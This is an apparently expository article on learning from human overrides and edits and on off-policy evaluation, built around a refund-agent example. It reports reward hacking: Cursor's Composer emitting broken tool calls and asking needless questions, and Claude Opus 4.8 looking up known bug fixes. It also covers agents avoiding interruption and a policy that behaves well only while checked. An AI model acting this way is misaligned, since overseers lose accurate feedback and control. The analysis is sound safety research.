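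MILE also learns from the steps where nobody took over, which HG-DAgger discards. If stepping in is easy, leaving the robot alone suggests that its actions were good enough. In a study with 10 users, MILE's model of when people step in predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on data from earlier rounds. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that the model accounts for only the current situation, so it can't represent people who wait to see whether the robot recovers. The model also assumes that people know what the robot will do. A clerk who has come to trust the agent with small refunds may never open an incorrect one, because they expect the agent to have handled it properly.

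### Corrections as hints

The people in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study weren't especially good at correcting the robot. After a corrective action, the robot needed on average 3.16 times as many steps to reach the goal as after the best action, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended further from the goal than it started. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections, so a developer who always labelled the human's action as preferable would often be wrong.

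Some of this may come from using a trained policy to judge the corrections, since a policy trained to do a task one way may undervalue other ways. For example, people sometimes grasped an object from a different side than the policy would have. The controls were also simplified, which may have made corrections clumsier than they would be with a steering wheel or a keyboard.

Teegavarapu and colleagues' remedy, Q-OIL, treats a correction as a hint about what to try. The robot earns a small bonus $b$ for each step of a takeover, which encourages it to explore similar actions. The difficulty is keeping the bonus from making takeovers attractive in themselves. Suppose that completing the task earns 1 point, the bonus is 0.1, the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the robot drops a peg, after which a person steers for ten steps. Discounted to the start of the takeover, the bonuses total about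 0.96. If a single value estimate includes them, the robot would learn that dropping the peg is worth about 0.95, almost as much as success, even if the task is never completed.

Q-OIL avoids this with two estimates. One contains only the reward for the task itself, and the other adds the bonus for the current step but takes the value of everything afterwards from the first:

$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')\big]$$

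$$Q_{\text{bonus}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r + b\cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{takeover}\} + \gamma\, Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')\big]$$

The policy learns from $Q_{\text{bonus}}$, with a weak push towards copying the corrections. Since $Q_{\text{task}}$ contains no bonuses, none can flow back to the mistake that caused the takeover. In a simulated navigation task that used a single estimate, the bonus spread to every square the agent had visited, and the agent got stuck. RLIF deliberately lets its penalty flow backwards because the steps before a takeover may deserve blame for it, even though they don't deserve credit for the rescue.

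Four people supervised six training methods on two simulated tasks, and Q-OIL had the highest success rates. RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed, but that is a short trial for a method that learns only from penalties. When simulated experts gave perfect corrections, methods that copy the expert, such as HG-DAgger, were competitive, so the choice of method depends on how good the corrections are.

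Unlike RLIF, Q-OIL also needs a reward $r$ that shows whether the task succeeded. A robot can check whether a peg is in its hole, but the refund shop has no such check. If it had one, it would have much less need to learn from its clerks' reactions.

### Edits

Editing an agent's draft reply or code overrides part of its work. A developer can train the agent on the edited version, penalise the amount of editing, or train the agent to prefer the edited version to the original. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* recommends the last method for users who improve a text without making it good, because the agent then learns that the edited version is better without treating it as ideal.

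The paper's guarantees for these methods rest on an assumption about users, much as RLIF's bound rests on one about experts. Let $q(y' \mid x, y)$ be the probability that a user turns text $y$ into $y'$ in context $x$, and let $\pi^{\star}$ be the ideal policy. The assumption is

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^{\star}(y' \mid x)}{\pi^{\star}(y \mid x)}$$

If the ideal policy would write one reply four times as often as another, users must change the worse reply into the better one four times as often as the reverse. Even then, if the agent writes both equally often, one in five edits between them replaces the better reply with the worse one. Training can average out errors of this kind, but not a clerk's habit of applying last year's returns policy, because those edits all go in the same direction.

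Penalizing an agent for how much users edit its text causes a different problem. The paper measures the amount of editing by edit distance, roughly the number of pieces of text that a user inserts, deletes or replaces. Changing "we can refund you" to "we cannot refund you" replaces one word, while a friendlier closing paragraph may add thirty. Training an agent to reduce this penalty would therefore do more to improve its closing paragraphs than its decisions.

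An edit also doesn't show why the user made it. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of an article, receives a paragraph and rewrites it as bullet points. The user may want bullet points always, only for articles or only this time. The paper's system uses a language model to infer the preference from past edits and applies it to later requests. It did better than the alternatives on two writing tasks, but GPT-4 simulated the user in both.

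*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* adapts the same tasks, also with simulated users. It finds that combining the ways of learning from edits works better than using any one alone. Its combined system tries several trained models during use and increasingly picks the one whose output needs the least editing. These results show that agents can recover a preference from edits when the simulated user has one and edits accordingly, but real users are less consistent.

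### Overriding a correct action

Measuring whether real overrides improve decisions is hard because it requires outcomes that don't depend on the operator's opinion. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses such outcomes from the bail courts of a large American city. An algorithm scores the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial and recommends release or detention, and then a judge decides. In 37,855 cases, 62 judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

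Angelova and colleagues compared the rate of misconduct among the defendants each judge released with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share. This prevents a judge from looking bad merely for being lenient. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, so the researchers estimated it using the roughly random assignment of cases to stricter and more lenient judges.

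The overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random whom to override. The remaining 10%, only about six judges, did better than the algorithm.

A developer couldn't have identified those six judges from the override log, because they overrode the algorithm about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The six seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

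An agent trained on all the overrides would learn mostly from judges whose overrides made things worse. Training only on the best judges' overrides would help less than one might hope, because the agent wouldn't see the information behind them, just as the refund agent doesn't know about the phone call.

Overrides did better at the online fashion retailer Zalando, where an algorithm sets prices and managers can replace them with larger discounts. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens et al., 2024) reports two randomised experiments that blocked some of these overrides. The first, on 32,000 products, blocked only overrides that were poor according to the company's own forecasts, and profits rose. The second, on 650,000 products, blocked overrides regardless of forecast quality, and revenue fell with no significant change in profits. Overrides with good forecasts had increased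 profits.

The managers' overrides were therefore a mixture, and the forecasts could be used to partly sort them in advance. The refund shop could similarly check each override against a forecast before training on it. But Zalando's managers were useful partly because they noticed fashion trends missing from the data. A filter built on the same data as the agent is likely to discard some of the overrides that could teach the agent the most.

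## How agents learn to avoid objections

Customers sometimes claim that a parcel never arrived although the carrier has marked it as delivered. Suppose the refund agent can refuse such a claim, grant it or ask for more information. Exactly one of these is right for each claim, but the agent can't tell which from the order record. Clerks react to refusals and refunds as before, overriding 5% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. But they override only 5% of questions, whether or not they were needed, because a needless question delays the customer by a day but doesn't affect the clerk.

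| Action | Chance that it is correct | Chance of an override | Reward for avoiding overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 25% | 31% | 0.69 |
| Grant | 60% | 19% | 0.81 |
| Ask for more information | 15% | 5% | 0.95 |

An agent trained for correctness would grant these claims, but one trained to avoid overrides would ask for more information, the response least likely to be right. If it switched from always granting to always asking, its override rate would fall from 19% to 5%, and the share of claims it handled correctly would fall from 60% to 15%. This is *friction avoidance*, a learned preference for actions that draw few objections, whether or not they are correct. The agent can learn this without any concept of clerks or overrides, because training makes actions that receive higher reward more likely.

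Careless clerks aren't enough to cause it. With $p$, $s$ and $f$ taken separately for each action $a$, the average reward of an action is

$$P(\text{no override} \mid a) = f_a + p_a\,(s_a - f_a)$$

If $s$ and $f$ were the same for every action, with $s$ above $f$, the action most likely to be correct would also earn the most. But the clerks let through 60% of wrong refunds and 95% of needless questions. Even a refund that was certain to be right would earn only 0.95, the same as a question. Better information about parcels would therefore give the agent no reason to stop asking.

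### Cursor Tab

Cursor's code-suggestion model, Tab, can show a suggestion or show nothing. In September 2025, Cursor announced a version that it had trained to make fewer, better suggestions. Jackson and colleagues illustrate the reward with three numbers: 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the user would accept with probability $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

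$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward is positive only if $p$ is above 25%, so the best policy is to make no suggestion below that level. A developer who wants a threshold of 40% can use rewards of 0.6 and −0.4 instead. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated because it also accounts for the size of the suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

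A coding assistant is often right to stay silent, because unwanted suggestions are distracting and sometimes no model could know what a programmer will do next. GitHub Copilot limited unwanted suggestions with a separate filter, which Parth Thakkar analysed in 2022. The filter scored each situation on 11 features, including whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and blocked suggestions when the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained the suggesting model itself to stay silent. This is more flexible, but it may leave developers nothing to check, whereas they could log what a separate filter blocked and review some of it.

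The threshold also applies to the chance that a suggestion is accepted, not the chance that it is correct. If a programmer accepts 60% of correct suggestions and 10% of wrong ones, a suggestion has a 25% chance of acceptance when it is 30% likely to be correct. If a fast typist accepts only 30% of correct suggestions and 2% of wrong ones, a suggestion would need to be at least 82% likely to be correct to reach the same threshold. A model trained on fast typists would learn to make very few suggestions, even if its suggestions were good.

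The new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If that rise is relative, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if users had accepted 300 of every 1,000 suggestions, they would now see 790, accept about 303 and reject about 487 instead of 700.

That may be a clear gain, but the 303 needn't be the same kind of suggestion as the 300. The new model might have dropped 50 suggestions that would each have saved a programmer several minutes of thought, and added 53 that finish a line the programmer was about to type anyway. Rewarding larger suggestions more makes this less likely, but a long suggestion can still be an easy one. There is also no record of whether users would have wanted the suggestions the model never showed. The two published percentages therefore aren't enough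 to tell whether the model withheld unwanted suggestions or useful ones.

The amount of suggested text that users keep is more informative than the acceptance rate alone. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new Copilot model had a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more "accepted and retained characters", so the rate didn't rise only because the model made fewer suggestions. However, counting characters still gives routine text the same weight as a difficult line of the same length.

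### Cursor Composer

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code at a user's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer on users' responses to the live version and releases an update as often as every five hours. Each update must first pass tests for regressions. Composer nevertheless learned two ways to avoid bad rewards.

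One case involved *tool calls*, the structured commands an agent uses to read a file or run a program. Cursor had discarded every example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to emit a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail and never received a negative reward for those tasks.

Suppose an agent completes 90% of 70 easy tasks and 20% of 30 hard ones, and gets a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. It completes 69 tasks, so its average reward is 0.69. If it instead breaks its tool call on every hard task, the training script discards those 30 examples. The agent then completes only 63 tasks, but its average reward over the remaining 70 examples rises to 0.90.

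An agent can learn to avoid objections without planning to. When an attempt at a hard task fails, training makes that attempt less likely. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so other outputs become more likely. These can include broken calls, which no example discourages if they are left out of training. Cursor's fix was to keep the broken calls in the data as negative examples. *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, by kalomaze, criticises leaving overlong answers out of training on the same grounds: "Masking does not induce pressure. It is the absence of pressure." The post cites the open-source project Open-R1, where rewards went up while test results got worse. kalomaze suspects that excluding answers was the cause but concedes that too many other things could explain it.

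Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. This was harder to recognise because asking is often good behaviour, and Cursor wants Composer to do it when a request is ambiguous. But part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and code it hadn't written couldn't count against it. Because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became the worse choice, as with the refund agent's questions. Jackson and colleagues say that the rate of editing drops steeply if this is left unchecked. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate, but they don't give the new formula.

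Cursor also reports an A/B test, in which different users get different versions at the same time. The improved Composer 1.5 made edits that stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, drew 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups and had 10.3% lower latency. An agent that avoided difficult edits by asking questions could also produce all three improvements. Its remaining edits would be safer and more likely to stay, users would have less to complain about than after a bad edit, and asking is quicker than rewriting several files. This probably isn't the main explanation, because Cursor had found and corrected the question-asking. Knowing the share of requests that Composer completed would help to settle the matter.

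### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues admit that training on live use gives a model more to exploit, but they argue that its exploits are also more likely to be caught. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, while real users trying to get something done are "less forgiving". They reason that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition, and each exploit exposes a flaw to fix.

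That argument depends mostly on its "if". Both of Composer's tricks worked because the reward didn't capture what users wanted. Broken tool calls and needless questions may well have annoyed users, but training discarded the broken calls and had no penalty for the questions. Cursor caught the excess of questions by monitoring Composer's behaviour, and the post doesn't credit users with exposing the broken calls either.

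Simulated tests can also expose cheating if someone examines more than the score. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a coding test based on real bugs that programmers have since fixed. In 63% of its successes, the model had looked up the known fix instead of working one out. When Jain blocked most internet access and removed the project's history, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

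Cursor saw something similar in simulated training tasks where Composer 2.5 had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that the model once recovered part of the deleted code's definition from a leftover cache file. Monitoring tools caught this, and again no users were involved.

Jackson and colleagues are right that a benchmark score alone doesn't show whether an agent cheated, but the same is true of a reward based on live reactions. With a benchmark, Jain could at least rerun the same tasks with the loophole closed and measure how much it had contributed, which isn't possible with a user's live work because the user can't repeat it under identical conditions.

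Live use removes some kinds of cheating. A user's request usually has no published answer for the agent to find, and if it did, most users would be glad to have it. Users also complain about code that crashes, even if it did well on a test. They are a good check on failures they can see, but they often miss work that an agent avoids without saying so.

Cursor continues to train Composer on live interactions and ships new versions several times a day. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. An agent can't as easily ask a question instead of delivering a finished result, but the result also contains more work that the user won't check.

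### What a question should cost

The refund shop could deal with needless questions by subtracting a charge $c$ from the reward each time the agent asks one. Take a claim for which a refund has probability $p$ of being right, and leave refusals aside. Granting earns 0.60 + 0.35$p$ and asking earns 0.95 − $c$, so the agent will grant the refund if

$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{0.35}$$

If asking carries no penalty, the agent always asks before granting a refund. With a penalty of 0.07, it grants refunds without asking when they are more than 80% likely to be right, and a penalty of 0.14 lowers that threshold to 60%. At 0.35 or above, it never asks, even when it has no idea what happened to the parcel.

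The shop can't work out the right charge from its log, because the charge should reflect how bad a day's delay is compared with a wrong refund, and the clerks' reactions don't measure that. The threshold also moves when the clerks' behavior changes, because it depends on the gap $s-f$, which is 0.35 for refunds. If tired clerks start approving 80% of wrong refunds instead of 60%, the gap shrinks to 0.15, and the same charge of 0.07 lowers the threshold from 80% to 53%. The agent would then pay out much more readily, even though nobody had changed the reward.

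### Interruptions that carry no penalty

An agent can learn to avoid being stopped even if nobody penalises it for being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for the more important job of carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it gets no reward. A trip outside therefore averages 0.5. The robot learns to stay indoors, although the rewards correctly specify the task and the person only meant to keep it dry.

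Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, a property they call *safe interruptibility*. Whether it does so depends on the learning rule. Two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the long-run value $Q$ of each action, as RLIF does. With $x'$ for the next situation, and the reward $r$ and discount factor $\gamma$ as before, they move their estimates towards

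$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(x',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa:}\quad r + \gamma\, Q(x', a'_{\text{taken}})$$

Q-learning values an action as if the agent will take the best next action, even if it actually took another. Sarsa uses the action the agent took next, even if an operator forced it. Suppose the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, and ignore everything after the first box. Q-learning then values going outside at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and Sarsa values it at 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Sorting boxes is worth 0.6, so the Q-learning robot goes out and the Sarsa robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in general and that Sarsa isn't. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

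This immunity depends on the reward being correct and on the interruption being treated as a change to the agent's action, not as an event in the world. If the robot's log recorded being carried inside as something that happens to robots outdoors, like getting wet, a robot using Q-learning would learn to stay inside too.

The agent also has to keep trying every action in every situation. If someone stops the robot every time it rains, it never learns the value of carrying boxes in the rain. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the probability of an interruption approach 1 only slowly. Their proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a finite number of situations and unlimited experience. Training a neural network on a few weeks of refund requests is far from meeting those conditions.

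They leave open whether *policy search*, which adjusts the policy directly, can be made safe in this way. Cursor's training of Tab is a form of policy search, as are most methods for training language models on rewards. Langlois and Everitt (2021) show in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that methods which simply look for the policy with the highest total reward adapt to overrides. Policy-gradient training on the rewards an agent actually receives has much the same objective, so it may well adapt too.

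Langlois and Everitt also built a small test in which an agent chose between doing a task in a simulation and doing it for real. Honest work paid 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and cheating paid 1 more in either case. If the agent chose reality, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation. If it cheated there, the supervisor made it abort the real task, for a reward of −3. Each learning rule reached the same policy in all 100 runs:

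| Learning rule | Where it works | In the simulation | In reality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat | −3 |
| Sarsa, using its own policy's action | Reality | Cheats | Tries to cheat | −3 |
| Sarsa, using the action taken | Simulation | Cheats | Tries to cheat | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Works honestly | Cheats | 3 |

Ordinary Sarsa avoided the place where the supervisor could step in. Evolution strategies, which try many policies and favour those that earn the most, found a policy that behaved well during the check and cheated afterwards. Langlois and Everitt consider the two rules with the worst rewards arguably preferable, because their failures make the fault in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

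A rule that ignores changes to an agent's actions is useful when a supervisor overrides them, but harmful when the agent caused the changes itself. In another test, a simulated agent could drink whisky on its way to a goal, which earned a small reward but made many of its later moves random. Rules that led the agent to leave its off switch alone also led it to drink the whisky, while rules that led it to avoid the whisky also led it to disable the switch.

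Deleting interrupted episodes from the training data can bias an agent, so it can't replace a suitable learning rule. *Safely Interruptible Agents* warns against the practice, and *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* works through an example with two routes. Before discounting, the first route is worth 1/3 and the second 1/2. Operators interrupt the agent whenever the first route leads to a particular bad state, and a script deletes those episodes. In the remaining episodes, the first route appears to be worth 2/3, so the agent chooses it and gets interrupted more often. More data doesn't correct the mistake. Discarding tool calls caused a similar problem at Cursor, because the discarded examples were disproportionately failures.

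### When the override is the reward

Q-learning's immunity comes from how it estimates the value of what happens next, so it doesn't extend to overrides that change the immediate reward $r$. Suppose the warehouse deducts 1 point from the reward for going outside whenever rain forces someone to fetch the robot. Going outside now has an average immediate reward of −0.5, so Q-learning values it at −0.5 + 0.9, or 0.4. That is less than the 0.6 for sorting boxes, so the robot stays indoors. Q-learning still finds the best policy for the reward it was given, as the proof guarantees, but that reward now includes a penalty for being fetched in the rain.

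The refund shop's reward comes entirely from clerks' reactions, so an agent that ignored them would have nothing to learn from. The same is true of RLIF, whose only reward is a penalty for takeovers. The shop therefore can't make its agent ignore all overrides, but it could separate them by reason. If a clerk stops every payment because the bank's system is down, training can treat the override as a forced action with no bearing on the refund. If a clerk stops a payment because the agent opened the wrong order, training should count the override against the agent. The shop would have to record the reason, preferably without making overrides more work, since that makes people object less.

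If the shop updates the reward model every night, the agent may be able to influence what the model learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn their reward function while acting on it, and show that such an agent may steer the learning towards a reward that is easier to earn. They call a learning process *unriggable* if the agent can't do this, and prove that a process is unriggable if it works by learning facts about the environment. Whether a customer's parcel went missing is such a fact, and the agent can't change it by asking questions. But it can change how clerks react, for instance by sending them so many harmless questions that they stop reading. A reward model that predicts reactions would then learn that the clerks are satisfied. To learn about the parcels instead, the shop would need to know how the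 clerks' $s$ and $f$ differ from one action to another.

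## Estimating from logs how a different policy would do

Suppose the refund shop's agent has not yet learned to ask about every missing parcel. It still grants some of these claims and asks for more information about the others. The shop wants to know how often clerks would object if the agent granted them all. It could deploy that policy and count the overrides, but it might pay out many wrong refunds. *Counterfactual learning* instead uses an existing log, produced by one policy (the *logging policy*), to estimate how a different policy would have done. A developer can then search for the policy with the best estimate.

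A different policy is hard to evaluate from a log because the log records only the reaction to the action taken. If the agent asked for more information about a phone, the shop knows that the clerk let the question through, but not what the clerk would have done if the agent had proposed a refund. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, call such logs biased, because they over-represent the actions that the logging policy favoured, and incomplete, because they contain no reactions to the alternatives.

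### Four claims

Suppose the logging policy chose at random with known probabilities. It granted claims under 100 dollars with probability 80% and larger ones with probability 25%, and otherwise asked about them. The *propensity* of a logged action is the probability that the policy would take it.

| Claim | Action | Propensity | Clerk | Reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle, 40 dollars | Grant | 0.80 | Approves | 1 | 1.25 |
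| Lamp, 60 dollars | Grant | 0.80 | Overrides | 0 | 1.25 |
| Camera, 300 dollars | Grant | 0.25 | Approves | 1 | 4 |
| Phone, 500 dollars | Ask | 0.75 | Approves | 1 | 0 |

The average reward is 0.75, but that includes a question the new policy wouldn't ask. Averaging only the three refunds gives 0.67, but small claims are over-represented among them. A large claim had only one chance in four of getting a refund, so each large refund in the log has to stand in for four large claims. Each small one stands in for 1.25 small claims. In general, the weight $w_i$ of a row is the probability of its action under the new policy $\pi$ divided by its propensity under the logging policy $\pi_0$. *Inverse propensity scoring* averages the weighted rewards:

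$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_i$$

For the four claims this is (1.25 + 0 + 4 + 0) / 4, or 1.31. An approval rate of 131% is impossible, but the method is right on average. For any one claim, with $w_a$ for the weight that action $a$ would get, the expected weighted reward is

$$\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid x)\,w_a\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid x,a] = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid x,a]$$

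The logging probabilities cancel, leaving the reward that the new policy would earn on that claim.

The estimate becomes more precise only slowly as data is added. Suppose half of all claims are small, and clerks would approve 90% of small refunds and 70% of large ones, so the new policy's true approval rate is 0.80. With 1,000 logged claims, the standard error of the estimate is 0.036. If the shop ran the new policy on 1,000 claims, the standard error would be 0.013. The 1,000 logged claims therefore give an estimate only about as precise as running the new policy on 120 claims.

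### Less noise, at a price

Most of the noise comes from a few rows with large weights. The simplest remedy is *clipping*, which caps every weight at some maximum $M$:

$$\hat V_{M}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min\{M, w_i\}\, R_i$$

With $M = 2$, the camera counts twice instead of four times. This reduces the noise but introduces a bias that more data can't remove, because large claims count half as much as they should.

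*Self-normalisation* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of rows:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}(\pi) = \frac{\sum_i w_i R_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

For the four claims, this gives 5.25 / 6.5, or 0.81. The result cannot fall outside the range of the logged rewards. It has a small bias, which disappears as the log grows.

A developer can also subtract a fixed baseline from every reward before weighting and add it back afterwards. *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Jeunen and Gupta, 2026) proves that this is at least as accurate as self-normalisation in large logs when the best baseline is used. Here the best baseline is about 0.72, and it reduces the standard error by only about 1% compared with self-normalisation. The gain can be larger when the two policies differ more. The paper still describes self-normalisation as a convenient default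 for very small logs.

The *doubly robust* estimator replaces the fixed baseline with the predictions of a reward model, $\hat r(x,a)$:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a) + w_i\big(R_i - \hat r(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the model's forecast for the new policy, and the second uses the logged reactions to correct it. Suppose the model predicts that clerks will approve 90% of small refunds, which is right, and 80% of large ones, which is too optimistic. The table compares the methods:

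| Method | Four claims | Average over many logs | Standard error, 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity scoring | 1.31 | 0.80 | 0.036 |
| The same, clipped at 2 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.023 |
| Self-normalised | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.022 |
| Reward model alone | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.002 |
| Doubly robust | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.022 |

The reward model alone looks the most precise, and it is precisely wrong.

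*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (Dudík, Erhan and colleagues, 2015) shows that the bias of the doubly robust estimator depends on the product of the errors in the reward model and the propensities. Suppose the logging policy granted 20% of large claims but the log records 25%, and the reward model is off by 0.10 on those claims. Inverse propensity scoring is then off by 0.14, but the doubly robust estimate is off by only 0.02. If either the model or the propensities are exactly right, the bias is zero. The estimator still needs enough data, because even a perfect model doesn't remove the noise in the clerks' reactions.

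### Searching for the best policy

The policy with the highest estimate may have scored well by chance. This is more likely if it favours rarely logged actions, because its estimate then depends on a few heavily weighted rows. The estimate is reliable for a policy that resembles the logging policy, since its weights are near 1.

*Counterfactual risk minimisation*, which Swaminathan and Joachims introduced, therefore penalises uncertain estimates. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, it chooses

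$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi}\left[\hat V_M(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\pi)}{n}}\,\right]$$

where $\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\pi)$ is the variance of the clipped, weighted rewards across the log and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one policy has an estimate of 0.82 with a standard error of 0.01, and another 0.88 with 0.05. With $\lambda = 2$, their scores are 0.80 and 0.78, so the first wins. The price is caution, because a better policy may lose merely for being unlike the old one.

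Swaminathan and Joachims tested this on four labelling tasks with known correct labels. They simulated a log by letting a weak classifier choose the labels and revealing only how many were wrong. On the task with the clearest gain, which had 22 possible labels, the weak classifier made 3.4 errors per item. Training with clipped inverse propensity scoring reduced this to 2.8, and adding the variance penalty reduced it to 2.2. A classifier trained on the correct labels made 1.2 errors per item. On another task, the penalty reduced errors only from 0.921 to 0.918.

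A flexible policy can also exploit the weights. Suppose a network memorises the four claims and repeats every logged action, including the refund for the lamp that the clerk overrode. Its weights are 1.25, 1.25, 4 and 1.33, and inverse propensity scoring gives it 1.65, which beats the 1.31 for always granting. Swaminathan and Joachims call this *propensity overfitting* in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*. They point out that the weights should average 1, so this policy's average of 1.96 is a reason to distrust its score. Self-normalisation lowers the score to 0.84. In their experiments, training with the self-normalised estimator consistently gave better policies than the conventional one did.

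### The conditions

Inverse propensity scoring gives the right answer on average under four conditions:

1. The propensities $\pi_0(a \mid x)$ are known, or the developer can estimate them well.
2. There is *overlap*: wherever $\pi(a \mid x) > 0$, also $\pi_0(a \mid x) > 0$. Any action that the new policy might take had some chance of being in the log.
3. No unrecorded factor influenced both the action and the reaction. Given $x$, the choice of action was independent of how the clerk would have reacted to each alternative.
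4. The distribution of reactions, given $x$ and $a$, is the same under both policies, and so is the distribution of requests.

The first three are easiest to satisfy when software draws the action at random, using only what the log contains, and records the probability.

The fourth is harder to satisfy with people. Clerks may examine an occasional refund among many questions more closely than they would if they saw only refunds. If so, their false-approval rate would rise when the new policy took over, and the old log couldn't show this. Customers might also file more claims once they noticed that the agent always pays. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) similarly distinguishes chatbot benchmarks, which use a fixed set of prompts, from live use, where the model and its users together determine which prompts come up.

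### An action that the log doesn't contain

Suppose another proposed policy grants small claims and sends a replacement for large ones, which the logging policy never did. Clerks would approve 60% of the replacements, so the policy's true approval rate is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.60, or 0.75. Because the log contains no replacements, large claims contribute nothing to the inverse propensity scoring estimate, which tends towards 0.45. Logging more claims would reduce the estimate's variance but not this bias.

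*Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that the bias equals the negative of the expected reward of the missing actions. Its direction therefore depends on how the shop assigns rewards. If an approval gets a reward of 0 and an override gets −1, the replacement policy has a true value of −0.25 but an estimated value of −0.05. Always granting refunds has a true and estimated value of −0.20. With these rewards, the shop would choose the replacement policy, because untried actions have no overrides on record.

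Self-normalisation doesn't solve this either. On the original scale, it would give an estimate of 0.90 for the whole policy, based only on its small refunds. The developer could at least detect the problem, because the weights would average 0.5 instead of 1. The doubly robust estimator fills the gap with the reward model's predictions about replacements, which no logged reaction can correct.

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies. A developer can forbid actions that the logging policy never took, but this may rule out the best one. It also requires checking the old policy at every decision and, after several rounds of training, every earlier policy too. The developer can instead extrapolate rewards from similar cases, but the results depend on how accurate the extrapolation is. The third remedy, which they found particularly effective, is to consider only policies that rarely take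 actions the logging policy never took. None of the three shows how clerks would react to a replacement policy.

Overlap can exist but be very thin. If an agent asks about large claims 99.9% of the time, each logged refund gets a weight of 1,000. As Swaminathan and Joachims made their logging policy less random, the improvement from training shrank, until the new policy only matched the logging policy's most probable choices.

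### Long answers

So far the agent has chosen between a few actions. When a language model writes a reply or a program, the action is the whole text. The model produces it one *token*, or word fragment, at a time, so the weight of a text is a product of ratios:

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to produce each of 200 tokens, the weight is about 190 million. If it is 0.9 times as likely, the weight is less than a billionth. Two policies that differ slightly at every token can therefore have almost no usable overlap on whole replies.

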